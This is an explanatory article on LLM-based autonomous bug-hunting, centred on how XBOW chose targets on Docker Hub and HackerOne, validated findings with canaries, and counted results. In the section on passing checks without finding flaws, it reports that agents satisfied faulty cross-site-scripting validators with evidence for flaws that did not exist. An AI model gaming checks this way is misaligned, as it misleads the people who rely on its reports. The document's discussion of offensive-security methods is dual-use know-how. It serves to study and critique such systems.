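# Autonomous vulnerability-discovery systems and how their targets are chosen

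## What does it mean for a bug-hunting system to choose its own target?

Autonomous vulnerability discovery is the use of computer programs to find security flaws in other programs without a person directing each step. The newest systems run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and can work through thousands of programs or websites. Their makers often call them fully autonomous, but the phrase normally applies only to the search. A person or a program also has to choose which software to search, and that choice can affect the results as much as the system's ability does, because some software is far easier to break.

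### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its security rules should prevent, such as reading another customer's records. Many bugs, such as a misplaced button, pose no security risk. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who maintain the software don't know about when someone finds it. Once a vulnerability is known, it may receive a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, the identifier lets different parties be sure they are discussing the same flaw. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,244 CVEs for 2025.

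Many organisations invite outsiders to look for vulnerabilities in their systems. A bug bounty programme is a standing offer to pay for vulnerabilities found within stated limits. These limits, called the programme's scope, set which websites people may test and which methods they may use. A vulnerability disclosure programme takes reports in much the same way but usually pays nothing.

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A crash often shows that the program has read or written memory it shouldn't have, and an attacker can sometimes use that to take control of the machine. The fuzzer reaches the code through a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to one part of a larger program. Google's documentation calls this a "fuzz target". A harness for a photo viewer might pass bytes straight to the code that decodes JPEG files. Code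 that no harness reaches isn't fuzzed, so whoever writes the harnesses has a lot of control over which code gets tested.

An LLM agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, and uses the result to choose the next one. Given source code, it can guess at a flaw, write an attack to test the guess, and revise. It can therefore find flaws that never cause a crash, such as a missing check on who may delete a file. But its reports are less reliable than a fuzzer's, because a fuzzer's crash comes with the input that caused it, while an agent can describe in convincing detail a flaw that does not exist. When Bajaj and colleagues used agents to search Windows drivers for flaws, most of the suspected flaws were false alarms.

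### Four decisions, and who takes them

Before a report reaches a maintainer, somebody or something has to decide:

1. which pool of targets to draw on, for example every project on a code-hosting site or every company that offers a bounty;
2. which members of that pool to attack, in what order and with how much effort;
3. where to look inside one target, down to the file or function;
4. which findings to report.

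A person can make each of these decisions directly, write a fixed rule that settles it, such as "take the hundred most downloaded", or leave it to a model's judgement of the particular case. Rules cause most of the confusion because they run without human involvement. This looks like a machine choosing, but the rule's author settled the outcome when writing it. As a rough test, if someone could work out the choice from the written instructions and the data without running the model, the choice belongs to whoever wrote the instructions.

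The pool of possible targets can be chosen by people, a rule or a model. Bajaj and colleagues at Arizona State University chose theirs themselves: the Linux kernel, the core of Apple's operating systems, Windows drivers, the built-in software of small devices, and about 25 web applications. A rule could instead include every project above some importance score. A model would be choosing the pool only if its instructions were as loose as "find flaws that matter" and it then settled on, for instance, hospital software.

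A person can pick targets from the pool by hand, a script can sort the programs by number of users, or a model can read a description of each program and rank them by how fragile they look. A system also chooses between projects when it spends ten minutes on one and a week on another, even though both are on its list.

Models often decide more once the target is fixed, though people and fixed rules still play a part. For Apple's system, Bajaj and colleagues wrote one list of modules and another of types of flaw, then prompted the agent with every combination, which is a rule applied to two human lists. For Windows drivers, the agents mapped the places where a driver accepts input, and the researchers suggested which to concentrate on. Bommarito (2026), in *Needles at Scale*, combined rules, a model and human judgement to narrow down the 7.2 million functions of a Windows installation. Fixed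 rules set aside boilerplate, a cheap model labelled functions for risk and for how easily an attacker could reach them, and filters that Bommarito chose cut the total to about 22,000. (He calls this "target selection"; below, the term means the choice among programs.) None of the 22,000 is a confirmed vulnerability, and Bommarito leaves open whether an agent with the shortlist would find more vulnerabilities than an agent without it. *Sift or Get Off the PoC* (2025) relies more purely on model judgement. A model compares a few items at a time for relevance to a question, and the method ranks the items from those comparisons. In one test it put the right cluster of functions first among 119, in 99 seconds and for $0.82.

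Agents and people can also share the decision about which flaws to report. The Arizona agents flagged more than 200 possible vulnerabilities in the web applications and ran a working attack for each against a local copy. A second set of agents kept only the flaws that a remote attacker could use, which halved the number. People then reviewed the rest by hand and still found many false alarms. One involved a leak of passwords to cloud servers that only a developer with access to the organisation's accounts could have triggered.

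### How "no human input" can be true

XBOW, which makes automated attack-testing software, claimed that its system "requires no human input". Mayoral-Vilches (2025) objected in *Cybersecurity AI* that XBOW's staff reviewed reports before submitting them. He counts anyone who can veto the machine at any point as part of the system. He proposes a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars, and says no system has reached 5 yet. He has a conflict of interest, because his own company develops CAI, the system he lists at Level 4.

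The objection about review is sound, but it concerns reporting. His scale grades systems on planning, scanning, exploiting and repairing, but not on choosing what to attack. A program could reach Level 5 and still attack only the targets on a list that a person gave it.

A bug-hunting system described as autonomous usually starts work after people have chosen its target. It may well then run for days without human intervention, as the entrants did in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge of 2023–2025. The organisers had selected the projects those entrants searched, according to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*. "No human input" accurately describes the search, but it becomes false if it is also applied to the choice of target or the reporting.

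Systems that search for bugs on their own, in software chosen by people, are older than language models. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Over 100 teams had started, according to the agency's contest page, *CGC*, and seven reached the final. Each had a cyber reasoning system, DARPA's name for a program that finds and patches vulnerabilities without human help. The seven machines attacked each other's software and defended their own for 96 rounds, a little over nine hours by the times in Lunge Technology's archive of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, came first, a result that DARPA (2016) confirmed after an audit. The machines did not choose the software they searched, which was custom-made with bugs hidden in it and ran on a network with no connection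 to the outside world.

OSS-Fuzz, which Google launched in December 2016, continuously fuzzes real software from a list of enrolled open-source projects. Projects apply to join, and Google's *Accepting New Projects* requires them to have many users or be critical to the world's computing infrastructure. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) described this test as intentionally open to interpretation. Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules* give a "criticality score" of at least 0.7 as an example, but the OSS-Fuzz team still decides which projects to accept.

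OSS-Fuzz, by contrast, has reported bugs without human involvement from the start. In an early case, the fuzzer for FreeType, a library that displays text on over a billion devices, hit a memory error a few hours after the faulty change went in. OSS-Fuzz automatically notified the maintainer and then confirmed his fix, all within a day. Google could automate reporting with a simple rule because a reproducible crash is itself evidence of a bug. An agent's written argument is weaker evidence, which helps explain why much more sophisticated systems still involve people at this stage. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that even in OSS-Fuzz, engineers check the work of Google's newer patch-drafting agent during its trial phase.

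### A worked example

Suppose a small security firm builds a bug-hunting agent. The founder, rather than the agent, chooses the pool of possible targets, a public catalogue of 200 open-source programs that open documents and images. The founder picks these programs because anyone may download a copy and attack it on their own computer.

A script then drops every program that fewer than 1,000 other projects rely on, which leaves forty. The firm can afford ten scans, so the script takes the ten programs that the most projects rely on. A rule has therefore selected the targets, within a limit set by the firm's budget.

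Each of the ten programs has about 100 files. A model scores each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a serious flaw, then passes the five most promising in each program to the agent. The model therefore chooses 50 of about 1,000 files. The agent works on them overnight and produces 30 candidate findings, meaning suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has confirmed.

In the morning a validator, which automatically checks whether a claimed vulnerability is real, reruns the 30 attacks, and 18 crash the program as described. This rule-based check settles the first part of the reporting decision, and an employee decides the rest. She compares the 18 crashes, traces them to nine separate flaws, and rejects one that only someone already in full control of the computer could trigger. The maintainers already know about two of the remaining eight, so she reports six. Three months later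 the maintainers have fixed three.

The firm can truthfully say that its agent searched all night with no human input, but not that the agent chose its targets. The founder picked a list of 200 programs, a script took ten from it, and the model made choices only within those ten. If a model had instead compared all 200 programs and argued for ten of them, it would be partly true that the agent chose its targets, even if the same ten came out. And if the founder had picked 200 abandoned hobby projects, the agent might have produced 90 candidates instead of 30 without being any better at its job.

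### Counting what a search produced

The firm could say that the invented agent found 30, 18, nine, eight, six or three vulnerabilities. Each number is a real count taken at a different stage: candidate, reproduced, distinct, confirmed, reported or fixed. The yield of a search is therefore meaningful only when the stage is given.

Counts from one stage can't be reliably converted into counts for another, say by assuming that every ten crashes make one bug. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) contains the classic evidence. The researchers fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small programming utility, and collected some 57,000 crashing inputs. They then rebuilt the program as it stood after each of its later changes, 812 versions in all, and ran every input on every version. If a crash disappeared with a particular fix, they assigned it to the bug that fix repaired. The 57,044 inputs that a popular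 fuzzer's own test for duplicates had passed as "unique" came from nine bugs. A stricter method, which groups crashes by the chain of function calls leading up to them, still gave 595. Runs with more crashes did not reliably contain more bugs, and one bug accounted for 31,103 inputs while another accounted for two. The researchers tested only one program this way and say the pattern needs testing on others, but the gap between crashes and bugs is too wide for a small sorting error to explain.

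Later stages introduce other distortions. The AI company Anthropic publishes a running count of the candidate vulnerabilities its Claude models have found in open-source software, which stood at 37,966 on 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 real, a true-positive rate of 94.2%. That rate can't be assumed to hold for the other 31,590, because the programme gives priority to more severe findings and the reviewed ones are therefore not a random sample. The findings judged real also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*.

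Findings can skip a stage, so those at one stage are not always a subset of those at the stage before. Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 3,225 went to them directly, without the outside check. Maintainers had fixed 629, but the findings had 733 public identifiers, because one finding can have two and an identifier can be issued before a fix. Bounty platforms record other outcomes as well. HackerOne, which handles reports for many organisations, lists "resolved" in its *Report States* beside "duplicate", "informative" (true, but needing no action), "not applicable" and "spam", so a count of submissions alone could include any mix of these.

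On its *OSS-Fuzz* page, Google credits the service with helping to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025. Anthropic's total of 37,966 in one year is not comparable, because it counts candidates rather than repaired flaws. Anthropic's count of repaired flaws is 629 in a year, against an average of roughly 1,500 a year for OSS-Fuzz. Even this comparison is unfair to the newer programme, because its maintainers have had much less time to write the fixes.

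## How did XBOW pick targets from 25 million software images and check what it found?

XBOW, whose "no human input" claim Mayoral-Vilches disputed, has used a language model to help choose its targets as well as to attack them. The programs came from Docker Hub, a public library of software images. An image packages a program with everything it needs to run, so anyone can download one and have a working copy within minutes. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor at New York University and an AI researcher at XBOW, described the search in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. ("Offsec" is short for offensive security, the testing of software by attacking it.)

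XBOW's abstract for the talk (2025) describes the agents as finding vulnerabilities "fully autonomously". That description fits the search inside each program, but XBOW's staff had made most of the other choices before the agents started.

### Ranking 25 million repositories

XBOW's staff chose the pool of targets by scraping Docker Hub, which gave them a list of about 25 million repositories, each holding the versions of one image. Anyone can publish on Docker Hub, so it holds student exercises and abandoned experiments as well as software that thousands of companies run. XBOW wanted to attack web applications, but much of what Docker Hub holds is other software.

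XBOW therefore ranked the repositories by how likely each was to hold a realistic web application. Four of the criteria came from Docker Hub's records: the number of downloads ("pulls"), the number of users who had starred the image, the date of its last update, and its size. These measures are rough. For example, an automated system that downloads an image every night adds to its pull count, so a high count needn't mean many users. But reading these values takes no judgement, so this part of the selection is rule-based.

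XBOW used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to assess the remaining criteria, which needed judgement. These were whether an image's contents looked like a web app, whether the project was mature, and whether its threat model made sense for the attacks XBOW wanted to try. A threat model describes who might attack a program, how they could reach it and what they would gain. A discussion forum on the public internet has an obvious one, because any stranger can send it requests and its server holds files that strangers shouldn't see. A file manager that runs only on its owner's laptop is a poor target for an attack that reads files, since it is meant to read its owner's files.

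The model therefore played only a small part in target selection. Staff wrote the questions, and the third depended on attacks they had already planned, so the model was judging which programs suited XBOW's method. They did not ask it which programs would do the most harm if compromised. Popularity is a partial proxy for harm, but a recipe organiser and a clinic's booking system with equal download counts could rank equally.

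Because XBOW used the question about maturity to favour mature projects over abandoned ones, its final count probably includes fewer easy findings and more flaws in software that people use.

### A hundred attempts at each kind of attack

XBOW then hid canaries in the selected images. A canary is a hard-to-guess string placed where an attacker should not be able to reach, so an agent that retrieves it has shown that there is a way in. Agents attacked each image 100 times for each of four kinds of flaw:

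- reading files on the server or running commands on it;
- SQL injection, which means slipping instructions into a program's database queries (XBOW tried this only where the program used a database);
- cross-site scripting, which makes a website run an attacker's code in another visitor's browser;
- server-side request forgery, which tricks a server into contacting a machine that the attacker can't reach directly.

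An image with a database therefore received 400 attempts, and one without received 300. A language model doesn't take the same route every time, so the agent may find a flaw on the fortieth attempt that it missed on the first. Because the number of attempts was fixed, the model also did not influence how XBOW divided its effort between programs, and promising targets got no extra attempts.

Agents had much more freedom within an attempt. One of the programs on Dolan-Gavitt's list of results is Scoold, which runs question-and-answer websites. According to its maintainer's account on the Scoold site, XBOW gave the AI a compiled copy of the program and told it only to find a way to read arbitrary files on the server. The agent decoded the compiled files, found the code that handles logins, and wrote a script that tried variations on a file path until one got past the login. XBOW says its system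 found the flaw "completely autonomously". The agent decided where in Scoold to look and what to try, but XBOW supplied the program and the goal. A human researcher then sent the report, and the maintainer fixed the flaw within a few hours.

Dolan-Gavitt recommends giving the agents the files inside an image, because they do better when they can read the application's code. He also recommends changing the standard administrator password that many programs come with, as an owner should after installation. Otherwise agents log in as the administrator and collect the canary. Testers should also close any network ports that the program doesn't need, because models are good at breaking in through internal services that an ordinary installation would keep private. In both cases the agent reaches the canary through a weakness in the test set-up, so the program's maintainers have nothing to fix.

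### Why a 99% accurate check is not enough

Agents that can run their own attacks can still report flaws that don't exist. Dolan-Gavitt showed a case where an agent tried to read the password file on a server, but made a quoting mistake in its command and read the password file on its own machine instead. The agent reported a vulnerability that didn't exist, based on real output from that command.

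Mistakes like this can be uncommon and still outnumber the genuine findings. Dolan-Gavitt explained why with a standard puzzle about a medical test. One person in 10,000 has a disease, and the test is 99% accurate both for people who have it and for people who don't. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about 100 healthy people test positive for every ill person who does.

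Take a million people. A hundred of them have the disease, and the test detects 99. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 positive results are therefore correct, or just under 1%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. If A means having the disease and B means testing positive, then

P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / P(B) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098.

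The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, but vulnerabilities are also rare. If an agent tests thousands of possible flaws, most of the ones that even a good judge accepts as real will be false alarms.

A larger pool doesn't by itself change the percentage of positives that are correct. Testing 10,000 people gives about one correct positive and 100 wrong ones, and testing a million gives about 100 times as many of each. But a company that examines ten programs can check every claim by hand, while one that examines thousands would need a department to do it. The percentage can also fall if the company runs out of promising programs and moves on to ones where flaws are rarer.

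Repeated attempts increase the number of false claims. Suppose an agent wrongly claims success in 1% of its attempts, independently each time. If it makes 400 attempts on a flawless program, there is a 98% chance that it will make at least one false claim. With 400 attempts on each of a thousand flawless programs, it would make about 4,000 false claims. XBOW's abstract gives this as the reason for automatic checks. If a check is conclusive, the agent can make any number of attempts without creating more work for human reviewers.

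Good target selection also makes positive results more reliable. If it raised the proportion of real flaws among the things tested from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the share of the 99% accurate test's positive results that were correct would rise from 1% to 50%, still leaving one false alarm for every real flaw found. At the original rate, 99% of positive results would be correct only if the test wrongly flagged no more than about one in a million cases without a flaw.

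Dolan-Gavitt told his audience "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability", as quoted in NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. XBOW had the model search for vulnerabilities and required it to provide evidence, which ordinary code then checked.

### Checks that need control of the target

The canary is the most dependable of these checks. XBOW's canaries were strings containing a UUID, a long identifier that an agent has practically no chance of guessing. For file reading, a script placed a text file with the canary on the server's disk, outside the folders that the website shows to visitors. For SQL injection, it added the canary to the program's database, and for request forgery, it put the canary on a second web server that only the target could reach.

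This last arrangement exposed a flaw (CVE-2025-27888) in Apache Druid, a database for analysing large amounts of data. Druid built a web address by joining pieces of text, and the agent found an input that sent the resulting request to the hidden server. The validator only compared the string the agent returned with the one the script had planted, so the same check works for attack methods that the validator's author didn't anticipate.

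XBOW could plant files on the servers it attacked because it controlled them: they were its own copies. On a company's live website, it would have needed the company's help. Dolan-Gavitt sorts validators by whether they need the target's cooperation and whether they need manual work. Automatically planted canaries need cooperation but no manual work, and he recommends them for large scans of open-source software. Docker Hub's downloadable software let XBOW use its best check on thousands of programs, but the need to control the server ruled out any service that exists only on its owner's computers, such as a bank's website.

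Some flaws can leave evidence that an outsider can check. For cross-site scripting, the agent supplies a web address. The validator opens it in an automated browser and looks for a pop-up with a particular message on the right site. An open redirect is a link on a trusted site that forwards visitors to a site the attacker chooses. For these, the validator confirms that the link starts at the target and ends at a domain XBOW specified.

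Cache poisoning takes more steps to confirm. Many websites store copies of pages to serve them faster, and an attacker can sometimes get an error page stored in place of the real one. XBOW's validator sends a normal request ten times to establish the usual response. It then sends an altered request, which should produce an error, and repeats the normal request to check whether it now returns the error. A random marker in each request keeps the broken page from reaching real visitors. Dolan-Gavitt recommends all three checks for bug bounties, where the targets are live sites that belong to someone else.

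When an agent reports an SQL injection, XBOW can have it supply two requests, one that should make the database wait for one second and one that should make it wait for five. The validator sends both and measures the difference in response time. Conventional scanners also send prepared tests, but an agent can adapt its evidence to the site, for instance by encoding the request in the format the site expects. Dolan-Gavitt describes as heuristic the checks for SQL injection, file reading and request forgery that work without planted canaries, and says they let through somewhat more false positives.

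People have to decide how strict to make a check, and a stricter one produces fewer false positives but rejects more real flaws. To test a claim that a flaw lets an attacker read files, XBOW could accept any request that returns the server's standard list of user accounts, but this would let through more false positives. It could instead demand a script that returns whatever file the validator specifies, but this would reject real flaws that expose only certain files. In a quarterly review of security research, Thinkst (2025), a company that sells decoys for detecting intruders, supported XBOW's preference for strict checks, arguing that at this scale false alarms would lead people to dismiss AI bug-hunters altogether. Nobody has a list of the flaws that XBOW's agents missed or its validators rejected, so even a search with no false positives could have overlooked most of the vulnerabilities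 in its targets.

### Passing the check without finding a flaw

Agents sometimes satisfied a faulty validator without finding a vulnerability. Dolan-Gavitt described three cases, all involving the check for cross-site scripting. In each, the validator had a gap that let an agent's evidence pass even though the website was sound. An agent trying to pass a check will take the easiest route, and cheating can be easier than finding an unknown flaw, so replacing a model's judgement with ordinary code only helps if the code is correct. Canaries are fairly resistant to cheating because the agent can't invent the right string.

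An agent can retrieve a genuine canary without finding a vulnerability. Many programs for home storage devices deliberately let their users read any file on the machine. An agent that uses this feature will find the hidden text file, and the validator will correctly confirm that it did, but the program is working as intended. Judging whether the agent should have been able to read the file takes some knowledge of the program's purpose. Using the earlier question about threat models to screen targets may remove some of these programs before the search begins, which is another way target selection affects the false-positive rate.

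Purpose matters most for business-logic flaws, where a program runs as written but allows something its owner's rules forbid. A common kind is the insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. For example, a customer changes the number at the end of a web address and sees someone else's invoice. The request and response both look normal, so a script can't detect the flaw without information about who owns the invoice.

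People can supply that knowledge by planting canaries by hand, in another user's private profile or on a page for administrators only. XBOW did this with Redmine, a project-management program, and its agent found a way around the program's access rules. But someone must first learn how each application works to decide what should be private in it, so the method suits a close study of one program better than a sweep of thousands. It also detects only flaws that reveal information, so it would miss one that let a stranger delete an invoice but not read it.

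Dolan-Gavitt suggested that future agents might plant these canaries themselves. He also thought his rule against letting models check their own work might not last, and pointed out that Google and OpenAI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that verified their own solutions.

XBOW has since relaxed the rule for IDORs. Muñoz (2026), in *Getting to "Should I?", Instead of "Can I?"*, says that fixed code can't settle these cases, so the company made a model the validator. In the first version, the model listed arguments for and against each suspected flaw and then decided. This worked better than the team expected, but the model didn't know how the application was supposed to behave. XBOW then added agents that log in as different kinds of user, such as a manager or an administrator, and use the application without attacking it. They write down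 what each role can and can't do, and the validator checks suspected flaws against those notes.

Muñoz reports that false positives fell significantly but gives no rate, and the medical-test calculation shows how much the rate matters. An agent that learns the rules by watching the application may also record a flaw as normal, for example if the program wrongly shows every customer's invoices to every other customer. Still, the approach extends automatic checking to flaws that the Docker Hub validators couldn't handle, and XBOW's agents have found real examples. *Tales from the Trace* (Losada Pita, 2026) describes two previously unknown IDORs in Spree, an open-source program for online shops, which its maintainers have since fixed.

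### What the Docker Hub search produced

By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities. Twenty-two had received CVEs and 154 were pending. (These add up to 176, perhaps because one report can lead to more than one CVE.) About 650 more issues were still waiting to be reported. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding maintainers and sending them the reports. For example, the agent found a way to read files through the demonstration page of MapProxy, a program that serves maps. The vulnerable page was running on servers on the public internet, but the maintainers had not replied 90 days after XBOW's report.

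Dolan-Gavitt gave each type's share of the reported flaws as a percentage. The counts below come from multiplying those percentages by the total of 174.

| Type of flaw | What an attacker can do | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected cross-site scripting | Run code in the browser of someone who opens a prepared link | 46.0% | 80 |
| Path traversal | Use a altered file path to leave the permitted folder | 10.3% | 18 |
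| Open redirect | Forward visitors from a trusted site to another one | 9.2% | 16 |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server contact a machine of the attacker's choosing | 8.0% | 14 |
| XML external entity | Use an XML document to pull in private files or make requests | 6.9% | 12 |
| Remote code execution | Run commands on the server | 6.3% | 11 |
| Stored cross-site scripting | Save code on the site that runs in other visitors' browsers | 5.7% | 10 |
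| Other file reading | Read private files on the server | 3.4% | 6 |
| Template injection | Insert instructions into the templates that build web pages | 1.1% | 2 |
| SQL injection | Insert instructions into database queries | 0.6% | 1 |

The 174 reports cover flaws of very different importance. The two kinds of cross-site scripting make up just over half. The reflected kind is usually one of the less serious flaws on the list, because the attacker has to persuade a victim to open a link. Remote code execution, which can give an attacker control of the whole server, accounts for 11 reports.

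The table also doesn't reliably show which flaws are most common in web applications, because XBOW's staff chose which attacks to run and could run them at this scale only where they had an automatic check. Business-logic flaws may be just as common in the same programs without appearing in the results. The 650 unreported issues could also contain a different mix of flaws, if XBOW first sent the reports that were easiest to deliver.

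XBOW's agents found few vulnerabilities for the number of attempts they made. According to its abstract, XBOW tested thousands of web apps. At 300 attempts per app, even 2,000 apps would mean 600,000 attempts. The 174 reported vulnerabilities and 650 waiting issues total 824, or at most about one for every 700 attempts. Several attempts may have found the same flaw, so this isn't the agents' success rate. But it does suggest why XBOW needed a check that was wrong less than 1% of the time, since a 1% error rate over 600,000 attempts could have produced thousands of false claims.

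The published totals don't all count the same thing. XBOW's abstract gives the search's total as "over 200 zero days", which is more than the 174 reported and far fewer than the 824 reported or waiting. Grunwald (2025), in *Black Hat*, a news report on the conference, wrote that the AI had found 174 real vulnerabilities, but Dolan-Gavitt's slide gives 174 as the number reported. The 22 with CVEs had at least gone through a step outside the search. XBOW's November webinar announcement, *200 Zero-Days, Zero False Positives* (2025), still gave the total as "200+", and its description said "near-zero" false positives, despite the "zero" in its title.

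Thinkst compared XBOW's results with the early years of fuzzing, when a new technique suddenly exposed many flaws, and wondered whether the agents would keep finding more or soon run out of the types they are good at finding. An unchanged round number in a webinar announcement can't answer that question. A better test would be to run the same agents and validators on the same images after the maintainers had fixed the first batch of flaws, and count how many they still found.

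## Who chose XBOW's targets on HackerOne, and what did the top ranking measure?

After Docker Hub, XBOW tried its agents on live websites through HackerOne, where the agents couldn't read the code and the company couldn't plant canaries. On 24 June 2025, XBOW announced that its agents had reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. *The Road to Top 1*, the company's account of how they got there, contains the "no human input" claim but also describes people working before and after the search.

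### Building a queue of targets

HackerOne's programmes cover hundreds of thousands of possible targets. XBOW could scan thousands of web applications at once, but it was a startup paying for its own computing, so its staff built extra software to find the targets with the best expected "return on investment".

The programmes' scopes had already limited which targets XBOW could test. Owners write these scopes for human readers, so a script can't reliably extract the rules. XBOW used language models to read them, and staff corrected some of the results by hand. Even so, one programme that barred "automatic scanners" removed XBOW.

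XBOW then put the permitted domains in a database and expanded each one into its subdomains, since an owner may permit everything under example.com without listing shop.example.com. The company attributes the expansion to "a bit of 'magic'" and hasn't published its method. Bounty hunters usually find subdomains by looking them up in public records, which takes no judgement.

Next, XBOW scored the sites. Its signals included:

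- the page's appearance;
- the server's response, such as a page, an error or a redirect to another address;
- login forms;
- the number of addresses on the site that accept requests;
- the technologies the site runs on;
- firewalls and other protections.

XBOW hasn't published the weights or said whether each signal raised or lowered the score. A firewall could count against a site because it blocks attacks, or in its favour because it suggests the owner has something to protect. Ordinary code can read most of these signals, although judging a page's appearance may have needed a model. Either way, people decided what made a target attractive, and they wanted targets that would give XBOW a good return.

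### Removing near-copies with SimHash

Large companies often keep several copies of one website, such as a live version and a dozen for testing. A flaw in one copy is probably in the others too, so attacking them all wastes money. XBOW grouped similar sites and concentrated on the distinct ones.

XBOW compared text using SimHash, which turns a page into a short string of ones and zeros called a fingerprint. Similar pages get similar fingerprints, whereas with an ordinary hash function, changing one letter of the page would produce a very different fingerprint.

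In this invented example, a page has five words and a fingerprint of four bits. An ordinary hash function gives each word its own four bits. SimHash counts each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1, then adds up each column.

| Word | Its hash | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| welcome | 1011 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| login | 1001 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| account | 0011 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
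| orders | 1110 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| help | 1000 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | | **+3** | **−3** | **+1** | **+1** |

A positive total becomes 1 and a negative total becomes 0, so the page's fingerprint is 1011.

Suppose the testing copy has "test" (0101) in place of "help". The totals become +1, −1, +1 and +3, and the fingerprint is still 1011. A cookery page with the words "recipes" (0100), "soup" (0110), "bread" (1100), "oven" (0101) and "flour" (0010) has totals of −3, +3, −1 and −3. Its fingerprint is 0100, which differs from 1011 in all four places.

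Real fingerprints are longer, commonly 64 bits. A program treats two pages as near-copies if their fingerprints differ in only a few bits, and somebody has to choose how many. A loose threshold saves money, but the program could discard a site that merely resembles another and miss any flaw that only that site has.

Two unrelated login pages may contain almost the same words, so XBOW also took screenshots with an automated browser and compared them by image hashing. In a simple version, a program shrinks each picture to a small grey grid and records, as one bit per square, whether the square is lighter or darker than average. Two screenshots of the same design then get nearly the same bits, even if a date or a banner has changed.

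### Who decided what

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Which websites outsiders may attack | People: the programmes' owners |
| Whether to use HackerOne, and which kinds of flaw to look for | People at XBOW |
| What each programme's rules permit | A model, with corrections by staff |
| Which sites promise the best return | Mostly a rule, built on signals that staff chose |
| Which sites to set aside as copies | A rule |
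| Where to look within a site, and what to try | A model |
| Whether a finding is real | A rule or a model, depending on the flaw |
| Whether to send the report | People at XBOW |

The model had the most freedom inside a site. XBOW's summary of a podcast with one of its researchers, *AI Hacking Agent and Human in the Loop with Diego Jurado*, describes a coordinating agent that guides a set of "solvers", each pursuing one attack objective.

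XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, said of the system, "You need to decide what you point it at", in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*. A user supplies a web address and perhaps a password, and the system then works alone until it reports its attacks. On HackerOne, XBOW's own staff and software chose the targets.

Staff also reviewed each report before it went out. XBOW says they did so to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools and that all its findings were "fully automated". The agents may have found every flaw before a person looked, but owners received, and the ranking counted, only reports that had passed the staff's review.

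### What happened to the reports

XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. It gave these outcomes in its June announcement; the shares are percentages of the listed total.

| Outcome | Reports | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12.5% | The owner has dealt with the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | 29.0% | The owner has accepted the report but not resolved it |
| New | 33 | 3.2% | Nobody has read the report yet |
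| Pending | 125 | 12.0% | The owner has yet to decide |
| Duplicate | 208 | 19.9% | The owner already knew of the problem |
| Informative | 209 | 20.0% | The report is true but needs no action |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3.4% | The report doesn't show a valid, reproducible flaw |

The categories add up to 1,044, about 16 fewer than XBOW says it submitted. Some of the missing reports may have been waiting for more details from XBOW, since HackerOne has a separate state for such reports.

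XBOW's own figures contradict its claim, in the same announcement, that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real security issue that needed action. Owners had accepted 433 reports, or 41.5% of those listed. They had marked 245 as informative or not applicable and hadn't yet decided on 158. XBOW also claimed to have reported "thousands" of validated vulnerabilities, but it had made only about 1,060 submissions.

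Leaving out the 158 undecided reports gives a fairer measure. Owners had accepted 49% of the other 886. Counting every duplicate as a genuine flaw raises the share to 72%, but some duplicates may not have been genuine, because an owner can also close a report as a duplicate of an invalid one.

A rejected report can still describe a real flaw. XBOW says many of the reports marked "informative" conflicted with programme policies, such as a rule against reporting flaws in another company's software or a refusal to consider cache poisoning. But XBOW's software had processed those policies before the search began. If the policies already contained these exclusions, then target selection or the final review failed, even where the agent's attack worked.

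XBOW also reported severity ratings for the previous 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. Of these 885 ratings, 59% were medium and a third were high or critical. The company attributes the ratings to programme owners, but owners can't have accepted all the rated flaws. Accepted reports and duplicates total only 641, so at least 244 of the rated reports were undecided, rejected or missing from the list of outcomes.

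### Why volume raises a HackerOne ranking

The ranking that XBOW topped measures reputation, a running total of points from each report. XBOW's score was nearly 25% above the closest human's, according to *AI tool Xbow becomes first non-human to top ethical hacker leaderboard* (Jacobs, 2025).

HackerOne's *Reputation* explains how reports change a researcher's points. These rules are from early 2026 and may have differed slightly when XBOW was competing. An accepted report adds 7 points, but HackerOne takes them back if the owner later closes the report as anything but resolved. A duplicate of a valid report can add 2. A report marked informative adds nothing, one marked "not applicable" subtracts 5, and spam subtracts 10. Researchers lose nothing if they withdraw an invalid report themselves, and XBOW's staff had withdrawn most of the 36 reports marked not applicable.

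A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's other bounties. It earns the full 50 if it is at least one standard deviation above the programme's average. A large payment from a generous company may therefore earn fewer points than a smaller one from a company that usually pays little.

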